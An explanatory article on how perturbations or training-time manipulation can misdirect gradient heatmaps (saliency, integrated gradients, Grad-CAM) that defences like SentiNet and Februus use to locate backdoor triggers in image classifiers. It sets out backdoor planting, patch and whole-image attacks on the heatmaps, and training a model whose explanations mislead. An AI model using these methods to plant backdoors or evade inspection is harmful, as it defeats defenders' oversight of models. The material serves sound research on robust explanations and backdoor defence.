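# How small perturbations misdirect the gradient heatmaps used to find backdoor triggers

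## How heatmaps are used to find backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network, during or after training, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Some defences search incoming inputs for triggers using a heatmap (often called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. The defender treats the highest-scoring region as the suspected trigger, then cuts it out or tests it.

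These defences all depend on the heatmap highlighting the trigger. Researchers have shown, mostly in work that was not about backdoors, that a small, deliberate change to an input can shift the highlighted area without changing the model's prediction. Whether this defeats a defence depends on how the defender uses the heatmap and what the attacker can change.

### Classifiers, backdoors and triggers

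Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, $x$ for short, and returns one number for each class it knows. These numbers are the class scores. In their raw form engineers call them logits; a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, the prediction is the class with the highest score:

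$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

The usual example of a backdoor is a stop sign with a sticker on it, and it comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started from a network that finds U.S. traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, and relabelled the doctored stop signs as speed limits. Then they trained the network on the mixture. On clean images its accuracy averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. On stop signs with the yellow square, it answered "speed limit" 90.3% of the time. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

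A buyer who tried this network on ordinary photographs would see nothing wrong with it, as the attacker intended. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives a backdoor attack two goals. The backdoored model should perform about as well as a benign one on clean data, and it should have a high attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-bearing inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) reports that poisoning 1% of the training images was enough for a success rate of 100%.

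The defender's model passes its tests, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like. But to use the backdoor, the attacker has to give the model an image that contains the trigger, so a defence that inspects incoming images might catch it.

This hope makes more sense for some triggers than for others. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, sort triggers into patches such as stickers, faint patterns blended into the image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and transformations such as a slight warp. *Trigger localisation* means finding where in an input the trigger lies. This task is well defined for a sticker, but much less so for the trigger in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), a sinusoidal signal superimposed on the traffic-sign image. That signal covers the whole image,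 so a defender can't remove it by cutting out one region. Heatmap defences therefore work mostly against patches.

### Heatmaps made from gradients

The simplest gradient heatmap asks how much the score would change if one pixel changed a little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it as the image-specific class saliency map; a common name now is gradient saliency. For pixel $i$ and class $c$ the heat is the size of a derivative:

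$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single pixel. Raising the pixel's red value from 232 to 233, with all else fixed, lowers the model's score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The slope is about −0.1 percentage points per step, and the heatmap uses its absolute value, so the heat at that pixel is about 0.1. A pixel whose brightening would lower the "cat" score therefore counts as much as one whose brightening would raise it by the same amount. Colour images have three derivatives per pixel, and the original method keeps the largest absolute value.

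Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives for the map in one forward and one backward pass. Nudging each pixel in turn would take 50,177 runs of the network for a 224 by 224 image, one for each pixel and one for the original image. This speed is a large part of why gradients appeal to a defender who has to check every input.

*Integrated gradients* spreads the same measurement over a path. The user picks a baseline image $x^0$ that is supposed to carry no information, often a black one, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averaging the gradient along the way:

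$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The heat at a pixel is the change in its value from the baseline to the image, times the average sensitivity of the score to that pixel along the way. The formula satisfies completeness, which means that the heat of all pixels adds up exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x^0)$, the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. However, a pixel that has the same value in both gets no heat. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a photographed camera get no heat, though they very likely helped the network recognise the camera. A black sticker used as a trigger would get no heat either.

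*Grad-CAM* works inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, holds in its late layers a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned feature occurs. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ for the number of cells in it. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over that map:

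$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces every negative value with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each 2 by 2. One has the value 3 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere, with an average gradient of 0.5. The other has the value 2 in its bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere, with an average gradient of −0.3. The weighted sum is 1.5 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the top left cell of the heatmap is hot. Grad-CAM therefore marks a place as hot when it contains features that push the class score up, on average over the whole map.

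The Grad-CAM heatmap has the resolution of the late layer, which is far lower than that of the image, so the software stretches it to fit. It is blurrier than gradient saliency but much less speckled, and it tends to form connected blobs, which helps when looking for a sticker. Grad-CAM might also suit backdoors in particular because it uses the activations of a late convolutional layer. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

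### Sensitivity and removal

A defender most wants to know whether the prediction would change if the suspect region were gone. None of the three formulas measures this, because a derivative describes the response to a tiny change, and peeling off a sticker is a large change.

For a simple enough model the two questions have nearly the same answer. If the score is a weighted sum, $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient at feature $i$ is $w_i$, and setting that feature to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$. Anyone who knows one number can work out the other. Deep networks are not weighted sums, and there the two can come apart completely. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based heatmaps, give a one-line example:

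$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays flat. It can serve as a crude trigger detector if $x$ is the amount of yellow at the foot of a stop sign and $f$ is the evidence for "speed limit". A large sticker gives $x = 2$, where the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so gradient saliency gives the sticker no heat. Removing the sticker sets $x = 0$ and drops the output to 0, which shows that the sticker caused the whole prediction despite its zero gradient. Engineers call this saturation. It involves no adversary, and a trigger that works very well could cause it by itself.

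Integrated gradients handles this case correctly. The slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly the effect of removing the sticker. Completeness guarantees this result when there is only one feature, because that feature must receive the whole total. With thousands of pixels, completeness still fixes the total, but how it is divided among the pixels depends on the gradients along the path.

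The direct alternative is to cover part of the image and see how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to find which parts of a scene matter for classification. Covering measures the effect of actually removing a region, but it takes a separate run of the network for every region and every way of filling it in. The researcher must also choose what to put in the region's place, and a grey box in the middle of a stop sign is itself an unusual input. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore place the methods on a spectrum, with plain gradients at one end, removal at the other and integrated gradients in between.

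### From heatmap to mask

A heatmap defence turns the picture into a decision in roughly four steps:

1. Run the model on the incoming image and note the predicted class.
2. Compute a heatmap for that class.
3. Keep the cells whose heat exceeds some threshold. What is left is the mask, the region that the defender treats as suspect.
4. Remove the region and classify the image again, or test the region to see whether it behaves like a trigger.

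The predicted class matters in the second step because, if a trigger has worked, that class is the attacker's target, and its heat should fall on the trigger. The standard versions of the last step come from two early systems. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) pastes the region onto clean images and counts how many change class, while Februus cuts the region out and uses a second network to repaint the hole. Both use Grad-CAM.

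Much depends on the third step, in which Chou and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the map's maximum. Here is an invented 4-by-4 heatmap for an image whose trigger covers the four bottom-right cells, C3, D3, C4 and D4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | **0.60** | **0.40** |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.70** | **1.00** |

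The maximum is 1.00, so the cut-off is 0.15. The four cells that exceed it (in bold) are exactly the trigger, so a defender can remove the trigger without removing anything else.

Now let the hottest cell, D4, swap values with the cell in the opposite corner, A1. The other fourteen values stay as they were.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
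| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | **0.60** | **0.40** |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.70** | 0.02 |

The cut-off is still 0.15 and the mask still has four cells, but one of them is now a harmless corner, so a quarter of the trigger is left outside the mask. That quarter may be enough to set off the backdoor, depending on the model. The same swap does more damage at a stricter threshold. If the cut-off were 75% of the maximum, the mask would contain only D4 before the swap and only A1 after it, so the defender would remove a harmless part of the image and leave the whole trigger in place.

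A threshold relative to the maximum has another weakness. If, instead of the swap, A1 in the first table rises from 0.02 to 8.00, the cut-off rises with the maximum to 1.20, and all four trigger cells fall below it although their own heat has not changed. Misdirecting such a map means moving its hot region away from the part of the input that drives the prediction. An attacker can do this without cooling the trigger, by making another part of the input hot enough.

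A defender could respond by lowering the threshold, but the larger mask would cover more of the real object, such as a stop sign, and the classifier would make more mistakes on clean images. For Februus, Doan and colleagues chose the size of the masked region by experiment, using for each task the largest region they could remove and repaint while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out images.

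### The assumption underneath

The four steps assume that the trigger drives the prediction, and that the gradient, or the quantity that Grad-CAM builds from gradients, is largest at whatever drives the prediction. Doan and colleagues state the first assumption outright, saying that the trigger contributes most to the poisoned network's decision. This is hard to dispute for a sticker that makes the network classify nearly any image as a speed limit, since that is more or less what it means for the backdoor to work. The second assumption is an empirical claim about what the heatmap measures, and it already fails for plain gradient saliency in the saturated detector above.

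Some direct evidence supports this method. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored classifier on German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger, and compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of a clean network. When the image contained the trigger, the hot area in the backdoored network's map for the attacker's target class lay on the trigger. Adding the trigger barely changed the clean network's map. This shows that an ordinary backdoor can be visible in an ordinary Grad-CAM map. But Xu and colleagues judged the maps by eye from example images, and they did not test how well the method works when an attacker tries to move the hot area.

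Chou and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker can disrupt the localisation, the later stages of their system fail too. A heatmap can go wrong in this way because a gradient may change quickly between neighbouring inputs even where the score hardly changes, a property called curvature.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still lists SentiNet and Februus as representative defences for a model in use. Two newer systems also locate a region of the image and then act on it, but without using gradients. CLIPGUARD, from *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), protects CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. It disturbs the image one grid cell at a time and records how far the embedding moves. These distances form the heatmap,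 and the system later removes the suspect segments and fills them in. TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), divides the image into regions, suppresses candidate regions and flags one when the prediction changes. Both systems need only the model's outputs, whereas a gradient heatmap needs access to its internals, so an attack that works by manipulating gradients will not necessarily work against them.

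### Three attackers

Experiments on misdirected heatmaps differ widely in what the attacker can do, so a result for one kind of attacker may not apply to another. Here, $\delta$ is the change an attacker makes to an input $x$, so the model receives $x + \delta$.

The *whole-image attacker* may change every pixel, but each only slightly: $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for all $i$, where $\epsilon$ might be 8 of the 256 brightness levels. A person looking at the result would usually notice nothing. Most demonstrations that heatmaps are fragile assume this attacker, as does the literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small computed changes that make a network err. Someone has to alter the digital image between the camera and the model, which a sticker on a road sign cannot do. An attacker who can adjust every pixel often doesn't need a backdoor, because they can force a wrong answer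 from a network that has none. Chou and colleagues found that noise over the full image could reproduce a chosen Grad-CAM map almost exactly, but set the attack aside because it was outside the threat SentiNet was designed to counter.

A *patch attacker* can change the pixels in one region $R$ by any amount but cannot change the rest of the image, so $\delta_i = 0$ for every pixel $i$ not in $R$. The patch could be a sticker, a printed pattern or an object placed in the scene. If the model has a backdoor, the patch is its trigger. Otherwise, the attacker computes an adversarial patch, a pattern that exploits weaknesses the network already has. In both cases, to misdirect the heatmap, the attacker must raise its values somewhere outside $R$ by changing only pixels inside $R$, the region they want to hide. An attacker who can change the whole image doesn't face this constraint.

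The *training-time attacker* shapes the model itself. Guo and colleagues distinguish full control, where the attacker trains the model and may choose the data, the labels and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), from partial control, where the attacker can interfere with only some of these, for instance by slipping doctored images into somebody else's dataset. Doan and colleagues assume full control, which is a realistic worry for anyone who outsources training or downloads a finished model. An attacker who chooses the loss function can in principle add a term that penalises heat on the trigger, so that the trained model produces misleading heatmaps. The attacker can then use an ordinary trigger, with no small perturbation to misdirect the heatmap.

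The three attackers differ in what they can change, but any of them may also be an *informed attacker* (often called adaptive in the literature), who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. One person can also fill more than one of the three roles. Someone who trained the model will normally come back later with a sticker, which makes them a patch attacker as well. Abbasi and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks such as AdvTrojan, in which the backdoor activates only when a poisoned model receives a carefully computed perturbation at test time.

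## Mathematical reasons a heatmap can move while the prediction stays

A prediction depends on the values of the class scores, while a gradient heatmap depends on their slopes. Two inputs can have almost the same score but very different slopes, just as two points at the same height on a hill can slope in different directions. An attacker can misdirect a heatmap without changing the model by finding two such inputs that lie close together. An attacker who trains the model can shape the slopes directly.

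### Slopes and second derivatives

Let $f(x)$ be the score of the predicted class and $g$ its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to each pixel. In gradient saliency the heat at pixel $i$ is $|g_i|$. Let $H$ be the table of second derivatives, which mathematicians call the Hessian:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope at pixel $i$ changes when pixel $j$ changes. If an attacker adds a small change $d$ to the input, Taylor's theorem gives the effect on the score and on the gradient:

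$$f(x+d) - f(x) \approx g\cdot d + \tfrac12\, d^{\top} H d, \qquad\qquad g(x+d) - g(x) \approx H d$$

The term $g \cdot d$ is the sum of each pixel's slope times its change. It is zero when $d$ is at right angles to $g$, that is, when the pixel changes that raise the score cancel those that lower it. Only the curvature term then affects the score. Suppose also that $d$ has length $r$ and that $H$ stretches it by a factor $\lambda$, so that $Hd = \lambda d$. Then the score changes by about $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$ and the gradient by about $\lambda r$.

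The change in the gradient is therefore $2/r$ times the change in the score, or 200 times for a step of length 0.01. Halving the step halves the effect on the heatmap but quarters the effect on the score, so small steps suit the attacker as long as $\lambda$ is large enough for the heatmap to move.

The attacker can let the score change somewhat, because the prediction stays the same until another class scores higher. A backdoor that works well produces confident predictions, which leave a wide margin between the predicted class and the others, so the attacker can change the score more without changing the prediction.

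### A two-pixel example

Here is an invented score for an image with two pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixel $x_1$ belongs to the trigger and $x_2$ to the background:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\cos(200\,x_2)$$

The slope in $x_1$ is always 1, and the slope in $x_2$ is $-2\sin(200\,x_2)$. With the trigger pixel fully on ($x_1 = 1$), the score and slopes are as follows.

| $x_2$ | Score | Slope at trigger pixel | Slope at background pixel |
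|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00785 | 1.00 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.0157 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

At first, the heatmap highlights only the trigger. Raising the background pixel by 0.00785, or two levels on the 256-level brightness scale, lowers the score by 0.01 and makes that pixel look twice as important as the trigger. Another increase of the same size returns the background pixel's heat to zero.

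The second derivative in $x_2$ is −400 at the start, so the approximations above predict a change of −3.14 in the slope and −0.012 in the score. The actual changes are −2 and −0.01. The approximations overshoot because the curvature shrinks along the way, but they correctly predict that the slope changes much more than the score.

Removing the trigger pixel would lower the score by 1, at least fifty times the effect of any change to the background pixel, which can move the score by at most 0.02. A defender who masks only pixels above 75% of the maximum heat would nevertheless remove the background pixel and leave the trigger in the image. At SentiNet's 15% threshold, the mask would include both pixels and the defence would still work. To push the trigger's heat below that threshold, the attacker needs a wave with a higher frequency. Replacing 200 with 700 in the formula gives a slope of −7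 for the same drop of 0.01 in the score, and the trigger's heat is then only 14% of the maximum.

Integrated gradients correctly identifies the trigger here. With a black baseline, it assigns a heat of 1 to the trigger pixel and −0.01 to the background pixel, because the steep stretches of the wave cancel along the path. They cancel exactly because the two pixels contribute separately to $f$.

The example proves that misdirection is possible in principle, but not that the gradients of trained networks change this quickly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed with experiments on real images that they often do. The paper also makes a point that applies to the invented function: the heatmap is correct at both inputs, since the score really is more sensitive to the background pixel after the change. The defender is misled because the network's sensitivities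 vary so quickly and because he or she reads sensitivity as importance.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

The derivation assumes that $f$ has second derivatives, but most image classifiers don't satisfy this assumption because they are built from units that apply ReLU, the last operation in the Grad-CAM formula. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions. Inside each region the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient is constant and $H$ is zero. At the border between two regions, the input to some unit changes sign, which switches the unit on or off and makes the gradient jump.

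Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two inputs and two units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

At the point (0.009, −0.011), only the second unit is on. The score is 0.0141 and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71), so the two inputs have equal heat. At (0.010, −0.009), both units are on. The score is still 0.0141, but the gradient is now (1.41, 0), so the second input has no heat. A step a thousand times shorter would change the gradient just as much if it crossed the border where the first unit turns on. With ReLU units, the attacker's difficulty is therefore the distance to a useful border.

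If the input moves on to (0.009, 0.011), it crosses another border, only the first unit stays on, and the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). The score is the same as at the start, and so is the saliency map, because the map ignores the minus sign. Misdirecting gradient saliency therefore requires a large change in the gradient, but such a change doesn't guarantee it.

Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the gradient can move along a path of constant score in a fully connected ReLU network. This limit grows with the number of kinks on the path and the size of the network's weights. Only experiments can determine how many kinks lie within a barely visible distance of a real photograph.

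ReLU units also cause the attacker a practical problem. A search that improves the perturbation step by step needs to know how the heatmap responds to the pixels, and inside a region it doesn't respond at all. Attackers get round this by running the search on a copy of the network with a smooth stand-in for ReLU called softplus, then using the finished image on the original:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

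As $\beta$ grows, softplus bends more sharply and matches ReLU more closely. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so the copy has a usable Hessian.

### Many inputs, many directions

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. The gradient is one direction in this input space, and the score doesn't change to first order along the 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to it. An attacker needs the score to curve strongly along only a few of these.

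Ghorbani and colleagues give a more precise argument from dimension. They start with the simplest model whose heatmap can change at all, a weighted sum followed by a curved function $\varphi$:

$$S(x) = \varphi(w\cdot x)$$

Its gradient is $\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,w w^{\top}$. Dividing the change in the gradient by the gradient itself gives the relative change in the importance of pixel $i$:

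$$\frac{(Hd)_i}{g_i} = \frac{\varphi''(w\cdot x)}{\varphi'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot d)$$

The attacker now moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This makes $w\cdot d$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over $n$ inputs, that sum is $\sqrt n$, which is about 55 for a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 image. The same invisible change per pixel therefore has seven times the effect on the larger image.

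This shows how small changes add up over many pixels, but it doesn't yet show misdirection. The right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on $i$, so every pixel's heat rises or falls by the same factor and the hot region stays where it was. The perturbation also runs along the gradient, which is the direction that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge the latter problem and turn to a network with a hidden layer:

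$$S(x) = \sum_{j} v_j\,\varphi(w_j \cdot x), \qquad\qquad g = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j$$

Each $w_j$ is a pattern of pixel weights, and the heatmap comes from a weighted sum of these patterns. The paper assumes that the patterns are orthogonal, to keep the algebra short. A step along one pattern $w_k$ then changes only that pattern's coefficient in the sum, so the shape of the heatmap changes. The gradient moves furthest when the step is along the pattern with the largest value of $|v_k\,\varphi''(w_k\cdot x)|\,\lVert w_k\rVert^2$.

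The gradient mixes all the patterns, so this step is not parallel to the gradient. If 100 patterns contribute equally, the angle between the step and the gradient is about 84 degrees, and the step moves the score only a tenth as much as a step of equal length along the gradient. The proof establishes only that the directions differ, and the size of the angle depends on the network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a trained softplus network. They concluded that the direction that most disturbs the heatmap can be perpendicular to the one that most disturbs the prediction.

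### Limits on how far the map can move

If the Hessian's size is at most $L$ everywhere within distance $r$ of an image, no change shorter than $r$ can move the gradient by more than $Lr$. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a short proof. In the two-pixel example $L$ is 400, so a step of 0.00785 can move the gradient by at most 3.14, and it actually moves it by 2. A related result in *SAFARI* (2022) limits the change in a model's loss to $\lVert g\rVert r + \tfrac{K}{2}r^2$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss and $K$ is the fastest rate at which that gradient can change. Low curvature therefore helps keep both the heatmap and the output steady.

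The effect on a mask depends on how much the gradient changes relative to its own size. For a score that is close to quadratic, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) bounds this relative change by the distance moved times a normalised curvature, which is the size of the Hessian relative to that of the gradient. A small gradient is therefore easier to redirect than a large one. This could be a problem for finding triggers, because saturation leaves only a small gradient, but only if the second derivatives have not shrunk along with it.

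The best-known limit on how much a heatmap can change while the score stays fixed comes from *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019). The inputs near an image that give exactly the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map but with many more dimensions, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the score fixed must move along this surface, so the heatmap can change direction only as fast as the surface bends. The *principal curvatures* at a point measure this bending, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. The *geodesic distance* between two points is the length of the shortest route between them that stays on the surface.

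Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, rescaled to length 1. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the principal curvature of largest size anywhere on the nearby surface, and $d_g(p, p_0)$ the geodesic distance. The theorem is

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p,p_0)$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof goes in four steps:

1. Multiplying out the layers of a softplus network shows that the size of its Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant made from the weights.
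2. For directions along the surface, the bending equals the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, apart from a sign.
3. If the gradient's length never falls below some number $c$, every principal curvature is at most $\beta$ times the constant from the weights, divided by $c$.
4. Adding up the turning along the shortest route gives at most the largest curvature times the length of the route.

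The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus, the nearby part of the surface is in one piece, the gradient does not vanish there, and the score stays exactly constant. It covers only the rescaled-gradient heatmap. For a true ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the right-hand side gives no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues relaxed the constant-score requirement in a later paper. There, the change in the unscaled gradient is at most the largest Hessian size times the length of any path between the two inputs.

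The two-pixel example shows how loose the limit can be. If the attacker also raises the trigger pixel by 0.01, the score stays exactly the same, but the rescaled gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0.45, −0.89), a change of 1.05. The largest curvature is 400 and the route along the surface is 0.0132 long, so the theorem's limit on the change is 5.3. This limit excludes nothing, because two gradients rescaled to length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

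A small upper limit would prove that a heatmap is safe, but a large one doesn't prove that an attack exists, since the attacker might be unable to move the image in any of the curved directions. The claim in the paper's title, that geometry is to blame, therefore rests partly on its experiments. In these, perturbing images produced heatmaps chosen in advance, and smoothing the network made this harder.

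### Changes confined to a patch

So far the attacker could change any pixel. For a patch attacker, who is confined to a region $R$, a small change shifts the slope at a pixel $i$ outside the patch by

$$\sum_{j \in R} H_{ij}\, d_j$$

When an attacker can perturb only a patch, the gradient outside it changes only through the mixed second derivatives that link a pixel in the patch with a pixel outside it. In the two-pixel example these are zero, so however curved the function is, an attacker who controls only the trigger pixel cannot raise the background pixel's heatmap value, as the whole-image attack does.

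A different function allows one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,x_1 x_2$$

If the background pixel is black ($x_2 = 0$), the gradient is (1, 0) with the trigger off and (1, 3) with it fully on. Switching on the trigger therefore gives the background pixel three times the trigger's heat, even though that pixel contributes nothing to the score. For a change this large, the attacker can add up the effect of the mixed derivatives along the path from the old pixel values to the new ones.

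In a convolutional network, two distant pixels interact only through units that respond to both. Units in the early layers respond to small neighbourhoods, while those in the late layers respond to much of the image, so a sticker can in principle change the gradient at distant pixels. The theorems above don't show how strong this effect is in a trained network. They concern overall curvature, which may be high entirely because of pixel interactions that a patch attacker can't use.

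### What changes in Grad-CAM

The theorems above do not cover Grad-CAM, which SentiNet and Februus use. Two ingredients of its formula depend on the input: the feature maps $A^k$ and the averaged gradients $\alpha_k$ that weight them. Before the final ReLU, a small change in the input shifts the heat in cell $(i,j)$ by about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\Delta A^k_{ij} \;+\; \sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\Delta\alpha_k$$

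The right-hand sum corresponds to the curvature effect, since the weights change only if the layers above the feature maps are curved or have kinks. The left-hand sum requires no curvature in those layers, because the features change.

Many networks have no curvature above the last feature maps. They average each map over its $Z$ cells and take a weighted sum, so that with weights $w_{ck}$ and a constant $b_c$ the score of class $c$ is

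$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

For such a network, Grad-CAM on the last feature maps has the weights $\alpha_k = w_{ck}/Z$, which are the same for every image. Before ReLU, the heat of all cells adds up to $S_c - b_c$, so the score fixes the total heat but not its location. Suppose a single 2-by-2 feature map has weight 0.5, the value 3 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere, which gives a heat of 1.5 at the top left. If an attacker moves the 3 to the bottom right cell, the hot spot moves to the opposite corner and the score doesn't change.

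Grad-CAM's averaging damps gradient changes that differ from cell to cell, but not changes that are the same in every cell. If the gradients in the four cells of a map change by +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4, the average doesn't move. Independent random changes over a 7-by-7 map shrink by a factor of seven. But a change of +0.4 in all four cells raises the average by 0.4, and an attacker can aim for changes with the same sign. The averaging also discards the positions of the gradients, so all the information about location comes from the feature maps, which Grad-CAM doesn't average.

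SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, which damps rapid changes in each pixel's slope. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the averaged gradient changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance, where $G$ is the maximum length of the gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of pixels does not appear in this limit. In the two-pixel example, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ shrinks the misleading slope from −2 to −0.27. Grad-CAM's average over cells provides no comparable guarantee.

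Whether an attacker can shift late features with only slight pixel changes depends on the layers below, so the formula alone can't determine it. The SentiNet developers succeeded with noise over the whole image, which suggests that attackers often can. A patch makes this harder, because the attacker has to create features that count towards the target class in cells the patch doesn't cover, and can do so only where those cells still respond to the patch.

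### When the attacker trains the model

A training-time attacker doesn't need to find curvature. Images take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the model's behaviour elsewhere is open. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income. Its weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so it discriminates heavily, and the gradient shows it. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant the quantity

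$$0.4\times\text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is zero. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score and change nobody's result. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the gradient now suggests that the decision is about money.

In the general theorem, a surface takes the place of the tax rule. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ (the *data manifold*) with $m$ dimensions, inside a space of $D$ input values, where $m$ is much smaller than $D$. Moving along the surface leads from one realistic image to another, so the model's outputs on the data fix its slopes in those $m$ directions. These outputs don't constrain its slopes in the other $D - m$ directions, which lead off the surface. Anders and colleagues prove that any smooth function on $S$ can be extended to a smooth function on the whole space with any smooth choice of slopes in these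 other directions. Near each point of the surface, they add a term that is zero on the surface and has the desired slope, then blend these local pieces into a single function.

For any classifier with bounded slopes and any target heatmap, there is therefore another classifier with the same output on every point of the data manifold and nearly the target heatmap. Testing on held-out data cannot distinguish the two classifiers. After the heatmaps are rescaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, each of the $m$ fixed components contributes at most 1 to the squared error and the others contribute nothing, so the mean squared error is at most $m/D$.

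Anders and colleagues write about unfair classifiers, but their argument also applies to backdoors. If an attacker always pastes in an identical digital trigger, its pixels never vary among the images that contain it, so any change to those pixels leads off the data. The attacker can therefore set the slopes in those pixels to zero and move the heat elsewhere. A physical sticker appears in varying light and at varying distances, and the model's outputs on those variations determine some of the slopes.

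The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues had to approximate it by minimising a loss that penalises both differences from the original model's output and differences between the heatmap and a target image of the number 42. On three collections of small images, the manipulated networks reproduced the target with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading heatmaps with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a third gradient method, all on images not used in training. Anders and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and the theorem concerns gradients with respect to pixels, so neither the experiment nor the proof covers Grad-CAM directly.

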